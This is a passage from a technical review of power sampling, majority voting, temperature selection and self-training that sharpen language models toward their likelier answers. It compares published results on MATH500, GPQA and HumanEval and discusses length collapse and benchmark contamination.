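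On MATH500, the differences are too small to rank the methods. Guo and colleagues also report the best of four threshold settings. When they repeated their runs with eight random seeds, their method still did better than Karan and Du's sampler on MATH500, but the two were about equal on HumanEval and GPQA.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

*Scalable Power Sampling* reports that Qwen2.5-32B solved 56.7% of HumanEval tasks with Karan and Du's sampler and 79.3% with trial continuations, both at α = 4. Methods that sample from the same distribution should get about the same score, and a gap of 37 tasks out of 164 is far too large for chance. Unless the two setups differed in some other way, at least one of the samplers was a long way from the power distribution.

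Talwar and colleagues looked for the cause in three of the methods. For the rewriting method, they ran chains of 400 proposals and found that as α rose, the chains settled on one likely text and stopped exploring. The sampler behaved much like a hill climber, a program that accepts a change whenever it raises the likelihood. They attribute this to the factor p(y′)^α / p(y)^α, which dominated the acceptance rule at high α.

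That explanation applies when the proposal temperature stays fixed as α rises. Karan and Du's proposals use a temperature of 1/α, so the likelihood factor largely cancels, as derived above, and acceptance depends mainly on the ratio of totals. But this ratio can be just as extreme. If a 300-token rewrite lowers the average Rényi entropy by only 0.02 per token, the ratio at α = 4 is exp(3 × 0.02 × 300), or about 66 million. The sampler is then certain to accept the rewrite and will almost never undo it. Ten attempts per block therefore amount to a search for confident passages, even though the acceptance rule is exact.

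A related problem is that a single trial continuation can dominate the correction, which averages each trial's probability raised to the power α − 1. At α = 4, if the likeliest of eight trials has a log-likelihood 5 higher than the next, it gets e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times the weight. Talwar and colleagues point out that the differences can be far larger over hundreds of tokens. When one trial dominates, the method picks whichever candidate happened to get that trial.

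With Power-SMC, the effective sample size dropped from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. This measure is 64 when all solutions have equal weight and 1 when one solution has all the weight. By the end, repeated duplication had left the 64 solutions with only six distinct beginnings. On the one MATH500 question plotted, the final log-likelihoods fell in the same narrow band at α = 1.5, 2 and 4, although the power distribution should shift toward higher likelihoods as α grows.

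The drop in effective sample size may depend on the setup. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, who include the developers of Power-SMC, ran a similar sampler with 16 solutions as part of a training method and measured effective sample sizes between 39% and 64% of the maximum. They, too, found that a poor choice of proposal makes the sampler collapse. When it drew proposals at a temperature of 1, one solution held all the weight from the first block onward.

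### Choosing the likeliest solution

If the samplers are really searching for likely solutions, a program that does so explicitly should perform about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested this with 16 solutions generated at a temperature of 0.25. Two baselines return the solution with the highest log-likelihood, one using the total and the other the average per token. Every 64 tokens, a third baseline keeps the four most likely partial solutions and replaces the rest with copies of them.

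The table also includes Power-RLOO, a training method described below. All sharpened methods use α = 4 or a temperature of 0.25, and each cell gives the MATH500 and GPQA scores in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
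| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Likeliest of 16, total | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
| Likeliest of 16, average per token | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Likeliest partial solutions | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

Copying the likeliest partial solutions scores within one point of Power-SMC on MATH500 for every model. This method does not sample from the power distribution, because it always keeps the top four partial solutions and ignores α when choosing them. On GPQA it scores 1.5 to 3.2 points below Power-SMC, but Power-SMC itself does no better there than picking the likeliest finished solution, and does worse than low-temperature sampling on Phi.

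Earlier comparisons had favored power sampling more clearly. Azizi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.0% on MATH500 when they chose the likeliest of 64 solutions and 71.5% with Power-SMC, which also scored higher in their five other comparisons. Talwar and colleagues' results agree where the two studies overlap. On the base model, choosing among finished solutions by total likelihood was no better than low temperature. Choosing by average likelihood per token still left a gap of 3.4 points, which only selection during writing closed. So search accounts for most of the gain on MATH500, provided the program can abandon poor beginnings early.

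### Training a model to match the power distribution

The samplers' failure to converge leaves open whether the power distribution itself would give good answers. Talwar and colleagues tested this by training. Their method, Power-RLOO, adjusts a model π to minimize

L = average of [log π(y) − α log p(y)] over texts y drawn from π,

where p is the original model. Substituting log p_α(y) = α log p(y) − log Z shows that L equals the KL divergence from π to the power distribution minus log Z. Since log Z does not depend on π, minimizing L brings the model closer to the power distribution without anyone having to compute Z.

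The training resembles reinforcement learning. The model writes 32 solutions to each question, and RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out") compares each solution's loss with the average loss of the others and makes those with lower loss more probable. The model samples at a temperature of 1/α throughout training, so it starts out matching token-level temperature and only has to learn the correction for what comes later in the text. Talwar and colleagues trained in stages at α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, with 200 steps each.

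On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Power-RLOO scored highest of all methods on both MATH500 and GPQA, and its lead over low temperature was larger on GPQA (5.9 points). On Phi it gained little, and its MATH500 score was lower than those of Power-SMC and all three selection baselines. The Qwen base model has no score because its outputs became too short.

They conclude that power sampling is valuable because it finds likely solutions, not because it matches the power distribution. The results for Phi and the base model support this, since the samplers that matched the distribution less accurately did better there. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are evidence against it, because the method designed to come closest to the power distribution also scored highest. With one training run on each of three models, neither pattern is well established. Because log Z is unknown, the loss L shows whether training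 is getting closer to the power distribution but not how far away it still is. The disappointing result on Phi might therefore partly reflect incomplete training.

### Why the shortest answers win

The base model collapsed because long texts split their probability among many wordings, as in the earlier examples where blank texts overtook full solutions and translations. At each step, the powered probabilities of all possible tokens add up to exp(−(α − 1)H), where H is the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution. This sum is less than 1 whenever the next token is uncertain, so every uncertain token reduces the total weight of everything that follows.

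Suppose H averages 0.05 per token, which means the model is nearly certain most of the time. At α = 4, all 600-token solutions have a total weight of about e⁻⁹⁰, while 100-token answers have a total weight of about e⁻¹⁵. If the model breaks off into a short answer with probability s, the weight of the short answers is multiplied by s⁴. It then equals the weight of the full solutions when s is about seven in a billion. If s is larger, the short answers outweigh the full solutions, whether or not the short answers are right.

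At an average of H = 0.01, the same calculation gives a threshold of 2.4%. A model that writes its solutions very predictably and rarely ends them early is therefore much safer. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not collapse, along with the sense of proper length that Talwar and colleagues credit to instruction tuning.

The samplers avoid the problem because they never find the short answers. An early stop with a probability of one in a million won't appear among 64 solutions, and low-temperature proposals make it rarer still. Karan and Du's sampler even lengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions, from an average of 600 tokens to 679, close to the GRPO model's 671. They welcomed this as a sign of more thorough reasoning, but one would also expect it from a sampler that explores only texts similar to ordinary solutions and misses the short ones, where much of the power distribution's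 weight may lie.

Another approach is to change the target. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues train a model on weighted solutions from a sampler like Power-SMC. After a solution ends, they keep lowering its weight at the average rate of the solutions still in progress, so that short answers don't gain an advantage. A second term in the loss keeps the model close to its original next-token probabilities at a temperature of 0.25. A single answer from the trained model was up to 23.0 points more accurate on MATH500 than one from the original model at the same temperature. It also scored 2.4 points above the published result for Power-SMC with 64 solutions, but that lead is smaller than the 2.9-point standard error they report for their own comparisons on 200 problems.

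These gains are much larger than Power-RLOO's, and both safeguards pull the model away from the exact power distribution. Together with the collapse, the gains suggest that likelihood is a good guide among solutions of normal length but a very bad one outside that range. This agrees with Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiments, where exact search scored slightly above beam search on the sentences for which they could fix the output length to match the human translation.

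### Results on other tests and models

Under the covariance rule, more sharpening helps only if the likelier answers to a question are more often correct. *When are likely answers right?* measures something close to this. For each question, it computes the rank correlation between log-likelihood and correctness across 32 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.25. The correlations were spread evenly around zero on tests of science, medicine, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. The average was positive only on MATH500. Correlations also tended to be higher for questions that the model usually got right.

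Because these answers came from low-temperature decoding, the correlations indicate how much power sampling could improve on it. They predict a gain on MATH500 and little elsewhere. The study found roughly this pattern when it tested Power-SMC and *Scalable Power Sampling* on base and tuned models from the Qwen and Olmo families. Both samplers reliably produced likelier answers, but these were not reliably more correct. No decoding method consistently beat a temperature of 0.25 across the six tests, even with the best setting chosen after the fact.

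Across different questions in the same test, answers with higher probability were often more accurate, and this relationship was almost perfect on MATH500, but sharpening cannot use it.

### Whether Qwen models had seen the problems

MATH500 is thus the test most favorable to power sampling, and the Qwen models have probably seen many of its problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and it answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest for 21.2% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B, from another developer, for 3.8%. None of the three models could do this for any problem in LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen2.5 models.

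Memorization would make sharpening look better than it is. A model that has memorized a solution can continue it with almost no uncertainty, and the power distribution and its samplers favor low-uncertainty continuations. Sharpening would then help the model recall the solution, but we couldn't expect the same gain on a new problem. Training with random rewards shows a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues confirmed that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that ignore correctness raises its MATH500 score, but on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards gave a stable improvement.

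They also found that the Qwen base models score much lower when the prompt uses the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from adapting to that format. Such low baselines exaggerate the gain over plain sampling from any method that makes a model's output more regular. They affect the comparison with low-temperature sampling less, because it starts from the same prompt.

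Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the gains. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, a model from a different developer, *Scalable Power Sampling* reports 36.6% on MATH500 at low temperature, 42.4% with Karan and Du's sampler and 46.4% with trial continuations. Phi also improved. But Wu and colleagues did not check either model for memorized problems, and DeepSeek-Math's gains did not extend to GPQA, where it scored 43.0% at low temperature but 34.5% and 36.4% with the two samplers.

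Testing on new problems would settle the matter, but the benchmarks in the four sampler papers are all older than the Qwen2.5 models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues evaluated their trained models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, but they pooled the two years. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones.

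## Voting and repeated sampling after sharpening

Most of the power sampling scores above are for one final answer per question, but many applications draw several solutions. One correct solution is enough if a program can check them. Otherwise, a common method is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which returns the most common final answer. Sharpening can make correct solutions more common and still change the result of a vote from right to wrong.

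### Counting texts and counting answers

Voting can choose the correct answer even if most solutions are wrong. If 30% of them reach the correct answer and the rest scatter over dozens of wrong ones, the correct answer gets the most votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 solutions raised the accuracy of the language model PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, sampling more solutions makes voting more likely to choose it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study of two models in which voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of GPQA Diamond questions.

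Voting is therefore a kind of sharpening, applied to answers instead of whole solutions. Given enough samples, it picks the answer whose solutions have the highest total probability. Power sampling raises each solution's probability to a power before these totals are taken, so it penalizes an answer whose probability is spread over many moderately likely solutions.

By the earlier formula, pass@k for a single question equals 1 − (1 − C)^k, where C is the total probability of correct solutions, so it doesn't depend on how solutions group into answers. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) uses the gap between pass@k and voting accuracy to measure how often a correct answer is among the samples but loses the vote.

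In the earlier example with 41 outputs, the two can differ if both correct outputs give the same answer and every wrong output gives a different one.

| Exponent α | Correct answer | Leading wrong answer | At least one of eight samples correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 98.3% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 99.5% |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 94.4% |

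Sampling at α = 8 rather than α = 1 raises both the chance that a single sample is correct and the chance that at least one of eight is. But the leading wrong answer has probability 0.52 at α = 8, so it wins a vote over many samples. It overtakes the correct answer at about α = 7.3, where the wrong text becomes twice as probable as each of the two correct texts. At every exponent below that, a large enough vote picks the correct answer. However, the correct answer's lead shrinks as α rises above 2, so a reliable vote needs increasingly many samples.

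Sharpening can also change the winner of a vote from a wrong answer to the correct one. If one text with probability 0.30 gives the correct answer and 40 texts with probability 0.01 each give the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins at α = 1, by 0.40 to 0.30. At α = 2, the correct answer wins, with a weight of 0.09 against a total weight of 0.004 for the wrong one.

### Pass@k under power sampling

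Karan and Du found that their sampler did not reduce pass@k. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it beat ordinary sampling at small k and matched it at large k, while the GRPO model's curve flattened early. *Scalable Power Sampling* reports the same pattern for up to 16 samples, with its sampler ahead at one, two and four samples and roughly matching ordinary sampling from eight onward.

Talwar and colleagues got a different result with Power-RLOO, which trains a model to match the power distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, pass@k fell as α rose, except that mild sharpening at α = 1.5 raised it at large k. They conclude that mild sharpening brings out solutions the model can produce but rarely does. At large k, pass@k depends mainly on questions with a small C, so it can rise if sharpening increases C on those questions and fall if sharpening eliminates their few correct solutions.

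The two findings are compatible if Karan and Du's sampler falls well short of sampling from the power distribution, as Talwar and colleagues argue. Separate runs start from different texts and may each reach a different likely solution, so together they could preserve variety that exact sampling at α = 4 would lose. Talwar and colleagues also plot a poor pass@k curve for Power-SMC, but they computed it from the solutions within one run. Many of those solutions share a beginning, so independent runs might do better.

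### Weighting votes by likelihood

Yang and colleagues tested how sharpening affects voting. They drew eight solutions per question at temperature 1 from three tuned models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, then compared several ways of voting over the same eight. The power-weighted vote weights each solution by p^(α−1), here p³, where p is the solution's probability under the model. Ordinary sampling already produces solutions in proportion to p, so each answer's share of the total weight approaches its probability under the power distribution as the number of samples grows.

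The tests were LiveAoPSBench (competition mathematics), PHYSICS (university physics) and BigCodeBench (programming). Programs have no short final answer to count, so for BigCodeBench the team used a method that picks a representative program by similarity. The last column shows scores with their repair, described below. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Model | One solution | Plain vote | Power-weighted vote | Rank-weighted vote |
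|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| PHYSICS | Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
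| | Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weighting scored lower than the plain vote in seven of the nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. It still beat a single randomly chosen solution in seven of the nine, but it lost much of the benefit of voting.

Yang and colleagues blame what they call coverage mismatch, in which power weighting favors individual texts even though a vote needs broad support for an answer. In the setting they examine most closely, the average probability of a correct answer rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but its average margin over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072. These numbers suggest that one of the eight samples was in effect deciding the vote. If a single answer held all the weight on every question, the average margin would be 0.464 − 0.536 = −0.072, exactly the reported value. With weights of p³, a solution whose log-likelihood is 2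 higher than another's counts about 400 times as much, and gaps between long solutions are often far larger.

That explains why the benefit of voting vanished, but not why Nemotron did worse than a single random solution on two tests. One possible reason is that total likelihood favors short texts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex models, found that choosing the program with the highest average log-likelihood per token beat a random choice, while choosing by total log-likelihood could be slightly worse than random.

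A vote over solutions from an actual power sampler might behave differently from a reweighted vote over eight ordinary solutions. To check, Yang and colleagues ran Power-SMC eight times per question, took a plain vote, and compared the result with a weighted vote over the solutions from one run. The two votes agreed on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But the weighted vote used solutions that Power-SMC had already steered toward high likelihood, and the model got 91% of the questions right, so the agreement does not establish that eight ordinary solutions are enough.

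Other ways of weighting votes by confidence have not helped much either. Althoubi tested seven of them on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests.

### Why one exponent changes some questions more than others

The second cause that Yang and colleagues identify is dose mismatch, their name for the uneven effect that a fixed exponent has across questions. In the earlier notation, the KL divergence between the sharpened distribution and the original is

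KL = (α − 1) L(α) − log Z(α).

Differentiating, and using the earlier results that L(α) is the derivative of log Z(α) and changes at the rate Var(ℓ), gives

dKL/dα = (α − 1) Var(ℓ),

with the variance taken under the current sharpened distribution. Near α = 1 the variance has hardly changed, so integrating gives the approximation mentioned earlier, (α − 1)²/2 × Var(ℓ). At α = 1.1, a question whose solutions have a log-likelihood variance of 4 has a divergence of about 0.02, and one with a variance of 100 has a divergence of about 0.5. Variance also tends to grow with length, because each token adds some of its own, so a fixed exponent will usually have a larger effect on questions that need long solutions.

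The effect on a vote can be extreme. Among eight solutions with evenly spaced log-likelihoods, the most likely one has 29% of the total weight at α = 4 if the spacing is 0.1, and more than 99.9999% if the spacing is 5.

### Replacing likelihoods with ranks

Yang and colleagues' repair, called Relative-Rank SoftSat, ignores the size of the gaps. It ranks the eight solutions by likelihood and lets u be the share of solutions that are no more likely than the one in question, so u runs from 1/8 to 1. The weight is proportional to exp(s), where

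s = 1 − (1 − u/0.75)² for u below 0.75, and s = 1 otherwise.

The weight rises quickly among the lower ranks and levels off near the top, so no single solution can dominate. The method then rescales the weights to average one, with a minimum of 0.75. With eight solutions, the three most likely get equal weights of about 1.15, and the two least likely get 0.75 each.

This rank-weighted vote beat the plain vote in five of the nine settings, tied in one, and lost in the other three by at most 1.0 point. It avoided the large losses mainly by staying close to a plain vote, since its weights are so similar that they can change the winner only when the count is close. The gains are also small; the 1.4 points gained with Ministral on LiveAoPSBench, for example, are seven problems out of 498.

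More samples may allow stronger weighting. Multiplying s by a strength β before exponentiating makes the weights more unequal. For Ministral on BigCodeBench, the best β rose from 0.25 with four solutions to 2 with 32. The team chose these values by their scores on the test itself, so those scores probably overstate performance on new problems.

### Choosing an exponent for each question

Xiao and colleagues adjust the exponent itself. In their study of 20 MATH500 questions, the best of five exponents for each question beat a fixed α = 2 by 13 percentage points on average and a fixed α = 4 by 17. Some of that gap is noise, because they drew 16 answers per random seed at each exponent. With a true accuracy of 50%, an estimate from 16 answers has a standard error of 12.5 points, so the highest of five such estimates would exceed the truth by nearly 15 points on average even if the exponent made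 no difference. More seeds would reduce this bias but not remove it.

By the covariance rule, α should rise if correct answers tend to be likelier than wrong ones. Nobody knows which answers are correct at the time of use, so the method, Adaptive Power Sampling, substitutes agreement. It draws four solutions at α = 4 with Karan and Du's sampler and gives each a score v, the share of the other solutions that reach the same answer. It also standardizes the log-likelihoods to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calls the results z. The update is

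new α = α + 2 × Cov(v, z),

with α kept between 1 and 8.

For example, suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with log-likelihoods of −20, −22 and −24, and a fourth gives 15, with a log-likelihood of −34. The scores v are 2/3 for the first three and 0 for the fourth. The covariance is 0.28, so α rises to 4.56. If the solution that gives 15 were instead the most likely by the same margins, α would fall to 3.44. The program repeats this with new batches until all answers agree, the covariance is close to zero, or it has used its budget of 12 solutions. It then draws any remaining solutions at the last exponent and takes a majority vote over the solutions drawn at that exponent.

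| Model | Test | Power sampling, α = 4 | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 74.8% | 81.4% |
| | HumanEval | 57.3% | 62.8% |
| | GPQA | 38.9% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| | HumanEval | 47.0% | 51.8% |
| | GPQA | 34.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL (tuned) | MATH500 | 49.4% | 54.9% |
| | HumanEval | 53.0% | 59.8% |
| | GPQA | 34.9% | 35.9% |

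Xiao and colleagues attribute the gains to the choice of exponent, but their main comparison can't separate the exponent's effect from that of voting. The adaptive method votes over up to 12 solutions, while fixed power sampling returns one. A vote over 12 solutions at α = 4 would be a fairer baseline, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

The exponent α also can't change much. The covariance cannot exceed the standard deviation of v, which is at most 0.29 for four solutions, so one update changes α by less than 0.6. A budget of 12 allows two updates before the last batch, which keeps the final α between about 2.8 and 5.2. The method therefore can't reach α = 16, the best value for one of the plotted questions, or α = 2, the best fixed value in the paper's own study. This makes it likely that voting accounts for much of the improvement. If so, voting and moderate sharpening can work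 well together when the solutions come from separate runs of a sampler and each counts as a full vote.

### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Agreement is a poor substitute for correctness on questions where the model repeats the same mistake. In the example above, α rises to 4.56 whether the answer 12 is right or wrong. If all four initial solutions share a wrong answer, the program stops adjusting α and draws the other eight solutions at α = 4, where the same answer will probably win the vote.

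*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such cases self-consistent errors. An error qualifies if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning. Voting can't correct these errors, nor can any measure of disagreement between samples detect them.

Writing out a chain of reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing the model. On five benchmarks, he measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on MATH500. It still rose when he compared only questions that the model got wrong repeatedly in both modes, so the increase is not fully explained by reasoning solving the easier questions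 and leaving the harder ones.

Voting did not become less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which most samples were wrong. On MATH500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher log-probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. This is a concern for methods that rely on likelihood, because it suggests that the relation between likelihood and correctness can reverse within one model. However, the measure covers only the final answer, whereas power sampling scores the whole solution.

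### The best temperature depends on the number of samples

Most repeated sampling uses token-level temperature, and the best setting usually rises with the number of samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* found that the best temperature for a Codex model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. In *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022), the combination of prompt and temperature that was best for pass@1 lowered Codex's pass@100 by 42.7 points.

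This happens because sharpening, as described earlier, raises accuracy on some questions but loses the rare correct answers on others. Those rare answers matter more with many attempts.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the success rate on each question changes with temperature in four models, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question had a single best temperature. If greedy decoding gave the right answer, the success rate fell as the temperature rose. Otherwise it started at zero, rose to a peak and then fell.

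They also derived which questions matter most for a given number of samples K. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, the benefit of a little more sampling is −(1 − P)^K ln(1 − P). For a fixed K, this is greatest when P satisfies K = −1/ln(1 − P), which gives a success rate of about 1% for 100 samples. More sampling helps less on much easier questions, which are nearly always solved anyway, and on much harder ones, which are almost never solved. The best temperature for 100 samples is therefore roughly the one that suits questions with a 1% success rate.

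Different questions favor different temperatures, so a mixture of temperatures might do better than a single one. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6 with 1,024 at each of several temperatures from 0 to 1.2, so the mixture also had more samples in total. Orly and colleagues found that, at equal budgets, the best possible mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K, but had only a modest advantage over a single temperature tuned for each K. Splitting the samples between two questions' ideal temperatures halves the number at each, so for hard questions it helps only if the success rate at the ideal temperature is more than twice that at a compromise temperature.

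The best temperature for voting also rises with the number of samples, but it soon levels off. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) found that it changed little beyond 32 samples on competition mathematics, probably because further samples rarely change which answer wins a large vote. *CarBoN* (2025) found that when the temperature was too low, voting over more samples gave only marginal gains for a small Llama model on MATH500.

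The best temperature also depends on the model. Du and colleagues recommend 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1, which involves almost no sharpening, for models tuned to the task. Models with lower next-token entropy on a task tended to do best at higher temperatures, which suggests that tuning had already concentrated their probabilities enough.

They find a good temperature without answer keys by raising it gradually and watching the average entropy of the next-token distribution. Entropy grows slowly at first and then rises sharply, which they interpret as the point where one unsuitable token starts to lead to more. They pick the temperature at which the logarithm of entropy begins to curve upward. Voting on mathematics problems at this temperature came within one percentage point of the best accuracy for all 13 models. Unlike Xiao and colleagues' method, theirs sets one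 temperature for a whole task and doesn't rely on agreement between answers.

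## Training a model toward its own likely answers

Power sampling and voting need extra compute for every question. A developer can instead do most of this computation in advance, by generating many answers with a model, keeping the likely ones and training the model to produce such answers directly. The developer doesn't need to know which answers are correct. Accuracy can at first improve as much as it does with training on checked answers, but it usually falls if training continues, sometimes to almost zero.

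*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can work. A model that learns only from its own outputs gains no new information, so the benefit has to be computational. A language model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model and prompt. A model may therefore assign a correct solution a higher probability than any other text and still rarely write it. Training makes that solution easy to produce. As with sampling, this helps only if the more likely answers are better.

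### Finding the answer to train on

Huang and colleagues reward a response y with log p(y), where p is the original model. They call a new model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a share ε of prompts, it gives the original model's most probable response a probability of at least 1 − δ. A δ below one half is enough in practice, because greedy decoding then finds that response. If the whole response has a probability above one half, each of its tokens does too, so greedy decoding picks every one. In the earlier two-token example, the most probable response had a probability of only 0.44, and greedy decoding missed it.

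Training a model to produce its mode, the most likely response to a prompt, requires first finding that mode by sampling. Huang and colleagues measure the difficulty by the coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/p(y\*), where y\* is the mode. If the mode has probability 0.1, 50 samples miss it 0.5% of the time; if it has probability 0.01, they miss it 61% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and observes their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. For long solutions, whose modes can be extremely improbable, finding the exact mode this way is infeasible. They therefore extend their results to an easier target, responses whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum.

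Huang and colleagues analyze two training methods. Best-of-N fine-tuning draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the most likely one and trains the model to imitate it. It needs close to the minimum number of samples set by the lower bound. The other method is reinforcement learning with log p(y) as the reward, which can explore responses that the original model rarely produces. For one simple class of models, they prove that this exploration removes the dependence on coverage.

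Best-of-N fine-tuning can sharpen very strongly because it keeps the most likely response, even when the others are almost as likely. In the earlier example with 41 outputs, one error is slightly more likely than either of the two correct outputs. A single sample is correct 40% of the time. The most likely of two samples is correct 46% of the time, but the most likely of eight is correct only 14% of the time, because a batch of eight usually contains that error. Reinforcement learning is less sensitive to such small differences, since the error and the correct outputs receive nearly equal rewards.

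### Why the reward acts as an exponent

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty that keeps the new model q close to the original model p. With log p(y) as the reward and a penalty of strength β, training maximizes

J(q) = Σ q(y) log p(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y)).

The second sum is the KL divergence from q to p. Collecting the terms in log p(y) gives

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) [log q(y) − (1 + 1/β) log p(y)].

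Now let α = 1 + 1/β. The power distribution satisfies log p_α(y) = α log p(y) − log Z, so

J(q) = −β KL(q, p_α) + β log Z.

The last term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best q is therefore the power distribution with exponent α = 1 + 1/β. A penalty of β = 1 gives α = 2, and β = 1/3 gives α = 4, a common choice in power sampling. As β approaches zero, the optimal distribution concentrates on the mode. Power-RLOO, the training method from the power sampling experiments, minimizes the same divergence.

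Repeating the process compounds the exponent. If each round reaches its optimum exactly and the next uses the result as its original model in both the reward and the penalty, the second round raises p^α to the power α, giving p^(α²). At α = 2, three rounds give an exponent of 8. For outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first output's share grows to 0.66, 0.87 and 0.98 after one, two and three rounds at α = 2. Weak sharpening also compounds, and 25 rounds at α = 1.1 give an exponent of 10.8.

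A penalty tied permanently to the first model can prevent this. If the reward comes from the latest model but the penalty still uses the first, an exponent of a becomes 1 + a/β in the next round. With β = 2, the first three exponents are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and later ones stay below 2. With β = 1, they are 2, 3 and 4, and later ones grow without limit. Real training only approximates each optimum, so these numbers indicate the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

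### One round of training

Huang and colleagues first tested selecting the likeliest of 50 sampled responses, without any training, on seven models, most of them instruction-tuned. This was more accurate than taking a single ordinary sample for every combination of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, and some models became less accurate as the number of samples grew. GPT-3.5, for example, did worse on grade-school mathematics because the likeliest responses were short and skipped the reasoning.

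Researchers fine-tuned two already tuned models on the most likely of 50 responses, in four cases where selecting that response had worked well. Ordinary samples from the trained models were more accurate than the original models' greedy answers. For Phi-3.5-mini, the relative gain was 19% on competition mathematics but only 2% on grade-school problems. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they overstate the method's typical benefit.

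Tomihari and Sato trained on samples from an approximate power distribution instead. They ran Karan and Du's sampler at α = 4 on 500 mathematics problems that were not in MATH500, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the solutions. This method, which they call power self-distillation, requires the slow sampler only once, before training.

| Model | Decoding | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Plain sampling | 50.8% |
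| | Temperature 0.25 | 68.3% |
| | Power sampling | 71.4% |
| Self-distilled | Plain sampling | 64.3% |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 72.2% |

The self-distilled model at low temperature matched power sampling while using less computation at inference. With plain sampling, however, it scored below the original model at low temperature, which needs no further training. As in the sampling experiments, most of the gain comes from lowering the token-level temperature, and training adds about 4 points.

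### Correcting for length

Training directly toward the power distribution causes the same length problem that made Power-RLOO collapse on a base model. In *PowerFlow*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw responses shrink almost immediately. When they trained on the average log-likelihood per token instead, accuracy rose at first but later fell because the model learned to add predictable, repetitive text that raised the average.

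Their remedy, PowerFlow, minimizes

(λ + [log π(y) − α log p(y)] / |y|)²,

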